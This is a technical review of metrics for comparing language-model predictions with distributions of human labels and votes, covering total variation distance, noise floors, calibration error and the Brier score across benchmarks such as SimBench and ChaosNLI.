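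The analysis consists of two regressions, which both control for the human entropy, the dataset and the model family. In the first, tuning lowers the entropy of the model's predictions by 0.11. In the second, which includes both tuning and the model's entropy, the score rises by 15.60 points per unit of entropy, and tuning adds 6.46 points at a given entropy. The effect through entropy is the product of −0.11 and 15.60, or −1.74 points before rounding. The total effect of tuning is therefore

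$$6.46-1.74=4.72$$

points. Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46 points to better instruction following, but the regression cannot identify the reason. Those points include every effect of tuning other than the change in entropy, and also any benefit from the switch to verbalized distributions.

The −1.74 is also an average over different kinds of questions. The second regression treats extra entropy in the model's prediction as equally helpful on every question, but spreading out a prediction helps when people are divided and hurts when they agree. On a benchmark with more questions that people agree on, the same analysis could show that narrower predictions help.

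### Equal scores from opposite errors

An average score can completely hide this split. The next table compares a model that always predicts 40/30/30 with one that always predicts 80/15/5, using a dataset with one question on which people agree and one on which they are divided.

| | TVD, people 90/7/3 | TVD, people 36/33/31 | Average TVD | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model (40/30/30) | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 9 |
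| Peaked model (80/15/5) | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 9 |
| Uniform guess | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0 |

Both models score 9, but the peaked model would predict near-unanimous answers much better than the flat one and close votes much worse. The scores also depend on the mix of questions. If people agreed on three out of every four questions, the peaked model would score 57 and the flat one 11. If people were divided on three out of four, the peaked model would score −120 and the flat one 4.

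Researchers should therefore report results separately for questions with low, medium and high human entropy. They should also report the uniform guess's result for each group, because a higher model score in one group may only mean that the uniform guess does better there too. Comparing the raw TVDs of the model and the guess makes this easy to check.

Among the Llama-3.1-70B models in SimBench, the base version scored 1.21 overall, the instruction-tuned version 16.56, and Centaur-70B, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, 8.54. The instruction-tuned version did best where people agreed, and its score fell as they became more divided, while Centaur's rose. Someone who wants to simulate a divided population therefore needs the breakdown to choose between these two, because the overall scores don't show this difference.

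### Evidence from 2026 models

More recent benchmarks suggest that the answers of newer general-purpose models still vary too little, although these benchmarks use measures that cannot be converted into SimBench scores. In *BehaviorBench*, six such models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, gave answers with standard deviations 53 to 70 percent as large as the human one. The figure for Centaur-70B was 93 percent, but Claude Opus 5 came closer to the human average.

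Most of these figures come from predictions for individual people, which partly explains the narrow spread. If a model gives its best guess for each person, the guesses will vary less than the people do, even if the model is very good.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) simulated the participants of 15 social science studies. Three frontier models matched the human response distributions less closely than a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In one study, all three gave answers that did not vary within a condition. Chiron, a model trained on human behaviour, had an error of 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the others. More capable models are therefore not necessarily better at this, although SimBench scores tended to rise with model size in 2025.

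Like SimBench, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses TVD for categorical answers, but it also tests individual answers where it can link them to people.

### Distance and the order of the answers

*Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) combines TVD with two simpler tests. The benchmark, released in April 2026, gives a model 50 YouTube comments about a new film or song. The model estimates, for example, what percentage of the comments are positive or how many discuss the acting. In separate questions, it has to name the most frequent and second most frequent categories.

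For the percentages, the reported score is one minus the TVD, so higher is better. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.881 and Qwen3-32B 0.689. The uniform guess gets 0.577, so Qwen3-32B's result is weaker than it looks. On SimBench's scale, these averages would give GPT-5.1 a score of 72 and Qwen3-32B only 26.

The conversion can also change which questions look hardest. GPT-5.1 scored 0.865 on questions about part of the comments, such as the share of positive ones among those about the acting, and 0.847 on questions about combinations of topic and attitude, which have more categories. But the uniform guess scores much lower on the combinations (0.485 compared with 0.594), so GPT-5.1's converted score is slightly higher there (70 compared with 67).

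The questions about the most frequent categories test whether a model puts them in the right order, which TVD can miss. If the true shares are 36, 33 and 31 percent and a model estimates 33, 36 and 31, its TVD is only 0.03, but it has the top two categories in the wrong order. The earlier prediction of 80/15/5 for a 60/30/10 split has the right order but a TVD of 0.20.

Different models also did best on the two kinds of test. GPT-5.1 gave the best percentages, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at naming the second most frequent category, getting 76 percent right to GPT-5.1's 73. Qwen3-32B got 41 percent right, not far above the 32 percent expected from random guessing.

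## Labels for German parliamentary speeches: how far human annotators differ from each other

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* measures the distance between people who label the same texts, using speeches from 1867 to 2025. This distance is a higher standard for a model than the uniform guess in SimBench, which is a low standard to beat.

Each item is a sentence that mentions migrants, with three sentences of context on either side. Annotators first decided whether the speaker expressed solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, a mixture or neither. They then sorted solidarity and anti-solidarity into four subtypes each, according to whether the speaker's reasons concerned belonging, need, economic contribution or cultural difference. The scheme therefore has four coarse labels and ten fine ones. For example, a speaker who says that an export economy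 needs qualified immigrants expresses exchange-based solidarity.

Five trained student assistants labelled 1,428 items, and four of them labelled another 756 from the 1860s to the 1950s. They often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.42 on the fine labels for the larger set and 0.37 for the older speeches. On the coarse labels it was 0.62 and 0.47.

The researchers calculated a TVD for each item with at least three human votes. The ensemble's distribution is the share of its three open models that chose each label, while a single model's distribution puts 100 percent on the label it chose. To measure how far humans differ from each other, the researchers randomly split the annotators into two groups ten times and averaged the distance between the groups.

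| Comparison | TVD, ten fine labels | TVD, four coarse labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the annotators and the other half | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Ensemble and annotators | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 and annotators | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and annotators | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| gpt-oss-120B and annotators | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and annotators | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled model labels and annotators | 0.75 | 0.59 |

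The last row assigns the model labels to the speeches at random, so only the pooled distribution stays the same.

### Panels of different sizes

On the fine labels, the ensemble's distance from the annotators is only 0.04 greater than the distance between half-panels of annotators, but this gap understates how much less the models resemble the annotators than the annotators resemble each other. The half-panels often have only two people each, and small panels differ more by chance. For example, if annotators are evenly split between two labels, two random pairs are 0.375 apart on average, while a group of three and a group of four are only 0.31 apart. If three more annotators replaced the three models, their distance from the full panel would therefore probably be below 0.45.

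A fairer test would compare both the ensemble and one group of annotators with the same second group, using equal numbers of votes.

A model's distance can also be smaller than the human distance. In the evenly split example, a model with an exact 50/50 distribution is on average 0.25 from a random pair of annotators, closer than another pair would be. A smaller distance may only mean that the model's distribution contains less noise.

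Single models are easier to compare with single annotators. The TVD between one label and the human distribution is one minus the share of annotators who chose that label, so GPT-5's average TVD of 0.57 means that 43 percent of annotators agreed with it on average. This average doesn't depend on the number of annotators. One annotator's average TVD from the others is the rate at which two annotators disagree, which the kappas and the overall label shares imply is about 0.5 on the fine labels and 0.3 on the coarse ones. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that another annotator would be closer to the panel than any of the four models.

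The researchers conclude from the ensemble's smaller distance that strong models reproduce human patterns of disagreement. Averaging explains part of this result. The TVD of an average of distributions can never exceed the average of their TVDs, so the ensemble's distance could not exceed its members' average of 0.58, even if the models and people disagreed on different speeches. The ensemble's distance is also lower than the best member's, 0.57, which averaging does not guarantee. This is some evidence for the claim, but testing whether models and people disagree on the same speeches would be more direct.

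### The noise floor

The noise floor is the distance expected from sampling alone, even if the model's distribution were exactly right. Suppose that $n$ people vote and the true share of category $k$ is $p_k$. The share observed in the sample has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)/n}$. For a roughly normal quantity, the average absolute error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. Adding up the categories and halving gives

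$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TVD}]\approx\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\sqrt{\frac{2p_k(1-p_k)}{\pi n}}$$

With $K$ equally likely categories, this simplifies to $\sqrt{(K-1)/(2\pi n)}$, the formula's maximum for $K$ categories. The next table shows the noise floor for several human distributions. The values for four votes are exact, and the others come from the formula.

| True human shares | 4 votes | 30 votes | 100 votes | 1,000 votes |
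|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal categories | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Five equal categories | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 60/30/10 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 90/7/3 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Halving the floor takes four times as many votes. Meister and colleagues give an error of 0.115 for 30 sampled survey answers, which fits the table because it lies between the values for a 60/30/10 split and five equal categories. If the model's distribution also comes from a sample, of $m$ answers, $1/n$ in the formula becomes $1/n+1/m$.

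The normal approximation is less reliable with very few votes. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, use an exact formula for the average error of a binomial count. When $p_k$ is below $1/n$, the formula reduces to $2np_k(1-p_k)^n$. For five equal categories and four votes, this is 2 × 4 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.66 votes per category. Dividing by four votes, multiplying by five categories and halving gives an average total variation distance of 0.41.

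Item-level TVD is therefore mostly noise when each paper has only a few reviewers. A model that perfectly predicted how reviewers in general would score each paper could still have an average TVD of 0.41 from the scores of the paper's four actual reviewers. Averaging over thousands of papers makes this figure more precise but does not bring it closer to 0, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel out.

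In *DeepInstructor*, a paper on evaluating research ideas, Pei, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the scores in 112,001 pairs of ICLR 2026 reviewers who rated the same paper. The two scores matched in 33.9 percent of pairs, differed by two points, the smallest possible difference on that year's scale, in 46.3 percent, and differed by four or more in the rest. The TVD between two single scores is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, so the average TVD between two reviewers was 0.66. A model that gives one score per paper and has an item-level TVD of 0.66 does as well on this measure as a second reviewer.

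Pei and colleagues prefer to count scores within two points of each other as agreement, which raises the rate to 80 percent. But most of this agreement comes from reviewers using a narrow range of scores. The correlation between two reviewers of the same paper was only 0.18, so their average squared difference was 18 percent smaller than for reviewers of different papers. Among pairs that differ by at least four points, the correlation falls to −0.60, because one score in such a pair has to be high when the other is low. Pei and colleagues argue from this drop that correlation is misleading, but the drop results from selecting only those pairs.

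### Corrections and intervals

The simplest correction subtracts the noise floor from the measured distance, but this usually removes too much, because noise raises small distances much more than large ones. If people are evenly split between two labels and 30 of them vote, the floor is 0.07. A model with a true distance of 0.05 then has a measured distance of 0.08 on average, and one with a true distance of 0.30 averages 0.30. Subtracting 0.07 would leave 0.01 and 0.23, both too low.

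A simulation can test whether a measured distance is larger than chance would produce. It repeatedly draws samples from the model's distribution, each with as many votes as the humans cast, and calculates each sample's TVD from that distribution. For example, if 17 of 30 people choose the first of two labels and the model predicts an even split, the distance is 0.067. About 58 percent of simulated samples would be at least that far from the model's prediction, so the votes give no reason to reject it.

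A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed votes, with replacement. A common interval is the middle 95 percent of the resulting distances. For TVD this interval tends to be too high, because each new sample adds noise to votes that already contain some. In the example, the bootstrap distances average about 0.09, which is about 0.02 above the observed distance of 0.067. Subtracting this difference from the observed distance gives a corrected estimate of about 0.04, which is better but still above 0.

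The bootstrap works better for comparing two models on many items. Each round draws a new set of items and calculates the difference between the models on it. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* uses 10,000 rounds to compare the models' F1 scores. On the fine labels for the larger set, GPT-5 led gpt-oss-120B by 0.015, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.059. The paper gives no intervals for the TVDs of 0.57 and 0.58, but such a small difference could also easily be chance.

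Berend and Kontorovich provide a more cautious alternative that holds for every distribution. They show that, when TVD is defined with the factor of one half, the expected TVD between a sample and its population is at most $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{K/n}$, and the probability of exceeding the expected value by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. On a five-point scale, the sample is therefore within 0.23 of the population with at least 95 percent probability for 100 votes, and within 0.07 for 1,000 votes. By the triangle inequality, a model's measured distance from the sample differs from its distance from the population by no more than the TVD between the sample and the population.

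More elaborate estimators offer little for short rating scales. *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* (2017) bounds the squared error of an estimator of the $L_1$ distance, which is twice the total variation distance. One term in the bound grows with the number of categories, but shrinks slightly faster as votes are added than the equivalent term for an estimate from observed shares. Another term doesn't depend on the number of categories and outweighs any gain when there are only five. *On Learning Distributions from their Samples* (Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2015) derives tight bounds on how well any method can recover a distribution from a sample, so a better estimator cannot fully replace more votes.

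A systematic error in the model's labels needs a different correction, because more votes would only measure the error more precisely. In the German study, the share of speeches by Left party politicians labelled anti-solidarity was 24.8 percentage points higher for Qwen than for people. For most of the false labels that the researchers checked, the speaker was criticizing an anti-migrant position and Qwen attributed that position to the speaker.

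The researchers therefore used design-based supervised learning, which predicts the human label shares for every speech from the models' labels. It measures the prediction errors on a random subset of speeches with human labels and uses them to correct the totals, giving more weight to speeches that were less likely to be selected. In tests with human labels for about a fifth of the speeches, the typical error in the label shares per decade fell from 0.077 to 0.042 for coarse labels and from 0.086 to 0.040 for fine ones. The method doesn't establish the right label for any particular speech.

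### Merging categories

Merging categories can only lower TVD because positive and negative differences inside a merged category cancel. If the model's share differs from the human share by $d_1$ in one category and $d_2$ in another, the merged category has a difference of $d_1+d_2$, and

$$|d_1+d_2|\le|d_1|+|d_2|$$

The distance stays the same if the differences have the same sign, or if one of them is 0. Otherwise it falls.

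Going from ten fine labels to four coarse ones lowers the ensemble's distance from 0.49 to 0.32. When people chose compassionate solidarity, which is based on need, gpt-oss-120B chose group-based solidarity, which is based on belonging, in 32 percent of cases. This common error disappears on the coarse scale, where both labels count as solidarity.

Merging the subtypes reduces the distance between the two groups of annotators more, from 0.45 to 0.19. More than half of the human distance therefore comes from disagreement about subtypes, while about two-thirds of the ensemble's distance remains after merging. The models often made errors that merging doesn't remove. They chose "none" too often, and most missed mixed positions. When the human reference label was "mixed", the ensemble agreed in 31 percent of cases, while individual annotators agreed with their colleagues' consensus in 42 percent.

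Merging labels also lowers the noise floor, which explains part of the drop in distance between human annotators. With four votes and equally likely labels, the floor is 0.66 for ten labels and 0.32 for four. Annotators' opinions on a single speech are usually less evenly spread, so the actual floors are lower, but distances measured with the ten fine labels are still much noisier.

How close the ensemble comes to human performance therefore depends on the labels. Its TVD is 87 percent of the way from the shuffled-label figure to the human figure on the fine labels, but only 68 percent on the coarse labels. Reporting only the fine labels would make the models look closer to human performance, even though their TVD is higher on those labels.

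### How many people a panel of models is worth

Adding more models to the ensemble would help only if they made different mistakes. All three models were wrong on two-thirds of the speeches that the ensemble got wrong. When two models were wrong on the same speech, they chose the same wrong label nearly half the time.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured this limit with a much larger panel. Each of 32 models gave one label to every question in three sets of 1,000 language-inference questions, which ask, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Each question also had labels from 100 people. They calculated the squared distance between the panel's label shares and the human shares, then worked out how many randomly drawn human labels would have the same expected error.

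If $h_{ik}$ is the share of human labels on item $i$ that are $k$, a sample of $m$ human labels per item has an expected squared error of $J/m$, where $J$ is the average of $1-\sum_k h_{ik}^2$ over the items. So a panel of models with squared error $E$ is as accurate as $J/E$ human labels per item. On one dataset, $J$ was about 0.454 and the panel's squared error was 0.197, so the 32 models were as accurate as 2.3 human labels per item. On the other two datasets, they were as accurate as 3.4 and 3.75 labels per item.

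The panel's average error for $m$ randomly chosen members follows a simple curve:

$$E_m=c+\frac{v-c}{m}$$

Here $v$ is the average squared error of one model, and $c$ measures how much the errors of two different models point in the same direction. Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves $c$ unchanged. An unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 human labels, and the panel of 32 reached at least 94 percent of that limit. On the same curve, an average single model was worth 1.0 to 1.3 labels, so the other 31 models together added between one and three.

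This result applies to models that each give one label. A model that writes out percentages might do better, because a single label cannot show how divided people are. The number of human labels that a panel of models is equivalent to also depends on the task. In a separate test, a different panel of 32 models judged whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic, and that panel was equivalent to only about 1.5 human labels.

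Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with models that were less accurate individually but made more varied errors. On all four datasets, some of the new panels were both more accurate and closer to the human distribution than the original ones. They chose the best of thousands of panels using the same items on which they measured the improvement, so the gain would probably be smaller on new items.

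Li and colleagues also measured how varied the panel's errors were, expressed as a number of human labels. This number was between 4.2 and 6.5 when they estimated the human shares from all 100 human labels per item, but between 3.4 and 4.4 when they used only five. Noise in the human shares adds the same error to every model, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

### Different groups of people

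All these comparisons treat the annotators as a sample of the people whose judgment matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that an LLM's measured agreement with humans can depend greatly on which humans are chosen. The study uses 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The ratings of one LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

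Across models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation with experts' ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers' ratings never exceeded 0.06. Random noise in the crowdworkers' ratings does not explain the difference, because one crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. A weak judge doesn't explain it either, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did.

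The two groups seem to have judged different things. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries accounted for 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1 percent in the crowdworkers' ratings. Differences between the source articles accounted for 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings. Narayanan doesn't identify why the groups differed. The experts saw each other's scores before a second round of rating and the crowdworkers did not, so the procedure may have mattered as well as expertise. The study covers only one dataset and one family of models.

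Two halves of the same panel may share an interpretation that other people would reject, and the distance between the halves would not show this. The German annotators had trained for the task and refined the guidelines with the researchers over several rounds. Their distance of 0.45 is therefore a reference for people with that training, and readers without that training might differ from the annotators more than the models do.

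## Disputed sentence pairs: human disagreement and calibration

Item-level distances are mostly noise when only a few people label each item. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 labels per item, which lowers the noise floor to below 0.06. Most items in its dataset, ChaosNLI, are pairs of sentences. For each pair, annotators decide whether the second sentence is definitely correct given the first (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

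Some pairs divide people almost evenly. In one pair, an elderly woman is making a design on a loom in the first sentence and sewing in the second. For this pair, 35 people chose entailment, 31 neutral and 34 contradiction.

The 3,113 sentence pairs come from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Nie and colleagues picked pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so disputed pairs are much more common in ChaosNLI than in the older datasets. With 100 labels per pair, the most common label changed for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs. A third part of ChaosNLI, αNLI, has 1,532 items with two options each.

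Careless answers can look like disagreement, so annotators first had to label five easy pairs correctly, and about 40 percent failed. After that, about one pair in ten was a hidden check with a known answer. Nie and colleagues then had a separate group of people give 100 more labels to each of 200 items from each part. On SNLI, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two groups, which runs from 0 to 1 like total variation distance, was 0.06. For nine language models, the distance from people was between 0.22 and 0.24. The shares of people choosing each label are therefore fairly stable, and these models from 2020 did not reproduce them.

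### Why the exact human shares fail a calibration test

A model has good confidence calibration if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 90 percent are correct 90 percent of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the items into bins by the probability of the model's top answer, then compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

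Here $|B_m|$ is the number of items in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of items. Calculating accuracy requires a correct answer for each item, and researchers usually use the label that most people chose.

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that measuring calibration against the majority label makes no sense for disputed items. Suppose that 70 percent of people choose the most common label on every item in a bin, and a model reproduces the human shares exactly. Its top answer is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100 percent, but its confidence is 70 percent, so its calibration error is 0.30. A model that gave the same labels with complete certainty would have a calibration error of 0, although its total variation distance from people would be 0.30 on every item.

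Baan and colleagues tested this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify sentence pairs, and compared it with an "oracle" that gives the exact share of the 100 annotators who chose each label. The last column of the table is calculated from the oracle's result.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle | Certain of the majority label |
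|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Items with all categories in the human order | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 | – |
| Average absolute difference in entropy | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 | – |
| Average item-level TVD | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.25 |

The oracle has the worst calibration error in the table, 0.25, even though no model could match people better. Its top label is always the majority label, so its error is one minus its average confidence. The majority label therefore had an average share of 75 percent, and a model that put all its probability on that label would have an average TVD of 0.25.

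The oracle's calibration error would be smaller on ordinary sentence pairs because people agree more about them. If everyone chose the same label for every item, the error would be 0.

The difficulty comes from treating the majority label as the correct answer. If a randomly drawn human label counted as correct instead, the answers an exact model gave with 70 percent confidence would be right about 70 percent of the time, and its ECE would approach 0 as the number of items grew. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) removes the noise from the random draw by comparing the average forecast in each bin with the average probability label, such as the share of annotators who said yes. An exact model then has an error of exactly 0. When Leznik instead used a cutoff to turn the probability labels into yes/no labels, the exact model's ordinary ECE stayed at about 0.115 however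 many items were simulated.

The same conflict appears between trained models. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained one model on the majority labels of ChaosNLI and another on the human shares. The model trained on majority labels had the better ECE, 0.036 compared with 0.098. But when Kohli compared the forecasts in each bin with the average human shares, that model had the larger error, 0.090 compared with 0.031. Someone who chose between the models by ECE would therefore pick the one that represents human disagreement less well.

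RoBERTa's figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the argument about the oracle applies to any model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine more recent LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on samples from ChaosNLI. The best of them chose the human majority label for 84 percent of the SNLI pairs and 72 percent of the MNLI pairs. When all nine agreed on an MNLI pair, they matched the human majority 91 percent of the time.

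### Entropy, order and distance

Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare a model's distribution with the human distribution on each item. The first is the model's entropy minus the human entropy, which shows whether the model's distribution is more spread out than the human one or less. The second is the proportion of items on which the model ranks all the categories in the same order as people do, from most to least common. The third is item-level TVD, the total variation distance between the two distributions on a single item.

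The next table applies them to three predictions for an item on which people split 60/30/10, using normalized entropy.

| Model's prediction | Difference in entropy | Same order of categories | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/60/10 | 0 | No | 0.30 |
| 90/7/3 | −0.47 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 45/35/20 | +0.14 | Yes | 0.15 |

The first two predictions have the same TVD, but the first favours the wrong label and the second is overconfident about the right one. The other two measures distinguish these errors.

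Entropy alone is a poor measure because it ignores which label has which share. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives a similar example for variance, another measure of disagreement. If 20 percent of people say yes and a model predicts 80 percent, the variances are equal although the distributions are opposite.

In peer review, rank correlation usually measures the order of items, not the order of categories within an item. A model can correctly predict the most common label for every sentence pair without identifying which pairs people dispute most, and vice versa.

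Comparing the order of categories is stricter than checking the top answer. RoBERTa chose the majority label for 74 percent of items but got the whole order right for only 62 percent. The measure can be too strict. For the pair about the loom, if one person switched from entailment to contradiction, the order of the top two labels would reverse. On items where everyone agrees, the two unused labels are tied, and Baan and colleagues leave open how to handle ties.

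*Threading the Needle* (2025) reports Kendall's tau alongside TVD. Tau gives partial credit when two rankings agree on the order of some pairs but not others. It takes the number of pairs in the same order, subtracts the number in opposite orders and divides by the total number of pairs. With three categories, swapping the top two leaves two pairs in the same order and one reversed, so tau is 1/3. Like the stricter measure, tau ignores how large the shares are.

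### What temperature scaling changed

Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average TVD only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling flattens a distribution without reordering its categories, so accuracy did not change, nor did the share of items for which the model ranked the categories in the same order as humans did.

Flattening a model's predictions lowers the TVD on some items and raises it on others. Baan and colleagues used a temperature of 2, which turns a prediction of 98/1/1 into about 83/8/8. This lowers the TVD from 0.49 to 0.42 if people split 50/50/0, but raises it from 0 to 0.15 if they split 98/1/1. After scaling, RoBERTa had fewer very large errors, but also fewer items on which it matched people almost perfectly. Its entropy went from 0.26 below the human entropy on average to 0.12 above it, so the scaled predictions were more spread out than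 the human judgments.

This was not quite a fair test of whether temperature scaling can match human shares. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that minimized calibration error on the test items themselves, so the calibration error of 0.03 is a best case. A temperature chosen to minimize TVD might have brought the TVD below 0.22.

Kohli found a similar trade-off with label smoothing, which mixes each majority label with a uniform distribution before training. For the third of items that people disputed most, the strongest smoothing matched the human shares slightly better than training on those shares did (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.143 compared with 0.167). For the clearest third, it matched them much worse (0.265 compared with 0.121). Smoothing treats every item as equally doubtful, so the model cannot learn from it which items people dispute.

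### Does item-level TVD reward honest forecasts?

Baan and colleagues also say that item-level TVD is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast after the outcome is known. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected penalty.

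If the human shares were known exactly, reporting them would give a TVD of 0 and nothing could do better. But researchers usually have only a sample of votes. Suppose that 70 percent of people would say yes to a question and researchers ask one person. A forecast of 70 percent has a TVD of 0.30 if that person says yes and 0.70 if the person says no, so its expected TVD is

$$0.7\times 0.3+0.3\times 0.7=0.42$$

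A forecast of 100 percent "yes" has a TVD of either 0 or 1, with an expected value of only 0.30. This overconfident forecast scores better than a calibrated one, so item-level TVD is not a proper scoring rule.

This holds for any majority. If the true share is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected TVD from one vote is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q=p+(1-2p)q$$

When $p$ is above one half, the expected TVD falls steadily as $q$ rises, so the best forecast is always 100 percent. With more than two categories, the expected TVD is $1-\sum_k p_kq_k$, and the best forecast puts all the probability on the most common category.

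The statistical literature had already established this for two categories, where the TVD from a single vote is the absolute error of the forecast. Brehmer and Gneiting show that absolute error is improper and that the best report under it is 0 or 1. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) derives the expected error above and also concludes that absolute error is improper. It adds that the absolute distance from the true probability has no linear equivalent, so no score based on single outcomes can replace it when comparing forecasts.

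The squared distance does have such a replacement, the Brier score. This adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the observed shares. In the example, the honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.42 and the flat "yes" has 0.60, so honesty now pays. With $n$ independent votes per item and observed shares $h_k$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k(q_k-h_k)^2\Big]=\sum_k(q_k-p_k)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

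The first term is 0 only when the model predicts the true shares. The second comes from sampling noise and is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare two models on the same items. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper with any number of votes, even one.

### How many votes are enough

TVD's bias shrinks as the number of votes grows. With two categories, the forecast with the smallest expected TVD is the median of the share that researchers would observe, and that median approaches the true share as votes are added. The table continues the example in which 70 percent of people would say yes.

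| Votes per item | Expected TVD, honest forecast (70%) | Expected TVD, flat "yes" | Forecast with the smallest expected TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 70% |

With two votes, the bias is towards underconfidence, because the most central result is one yes and one no. With two categories and $n$ votes, the best forecast is always within $1/n$ of the true share, so with 100 votes it is off by at most one percentage point. Baan and colleagues' claim is therefore wrong in general, but the error has little effect on their results.

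When people mostly agree, five votes are too few for TVD to favor the accurate forecast. If 90 percent of people would say yes, all five voters say yes 59 percent of the time. Predicting 100 percent yes therefore has a lower expected TVD (0.10) than predicting the true 90 percent (0.12).

Datasets of this size are common. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems predicted the distribution of annotators' labels. One dataset asked whether replies on social media were ironic and had about five annotators per item. The organizers scored it by the average Manhattan distance, or summed absolute deviation. A system could therefore have improved its expected score by rounding its forecasts to 0 or 100 percent for items with strong agreement.

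However, the Brier score is harder to interpret than TVD, which is a share of ratings, and squaring gives large errors extra weight. If one model's errors on an item are +20, −20 and 0 percentage points, and another's are +22, −11 and −11, the first has the smaller TVD (0.20 compared with 0.22), but the second has the smaller squared error (0.073 compared with 0.080). Reporting both measures, as *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) does with the Manhattan distance and the Brier score, avoids relying on either one alone. When each item has only a few votes, the Brier score is the safer basis for choosing a model.

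### Training LLM judges on single votes

An improper score does more harm in training than in evaluation, because the model learns to exploit it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained LLM judges to state the probability that a rater would prefer the second of two responses. They spent the same number of votes in two ways. In one, a judge learned to write the observed share for 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each. In the other, a judge learned by reinforcement learning from 50,000 comparisons with a single vote each. For a stated probability $q$ and a vote $y$ of 0 or 1, the reward was

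$$R=1-(q-y)^2$$

This reward is a form of the Brier score for two options, so a judge maximizes its expected reward by stating the true share, even though it gets at most one vote per comparison. If the reward were $1-|q-y|$, the judge would maximize it by stating 0 or 100 percent.

The next table gives the mean squared error between the judges' probabilities and the shares of ten votes on new comparisons.

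| Judge | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, stating a probability directly | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Trained on ten votes per comparison | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Trained on single votes with the Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Temperature scaling of token probabilities, without training | 0.084 | 0.117 |

Training on single votes gave the best match for both models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger variety of comparisons, but the training method also differed, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

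They also say that their methods beat all the alternatives on every measure, but their results for Gemma contradict this. Temperature scaling gave a smaller squared error than training on ten votes, and its calibration error (0.083) was lower than that of the judge trained with the Brier reward (0.088).

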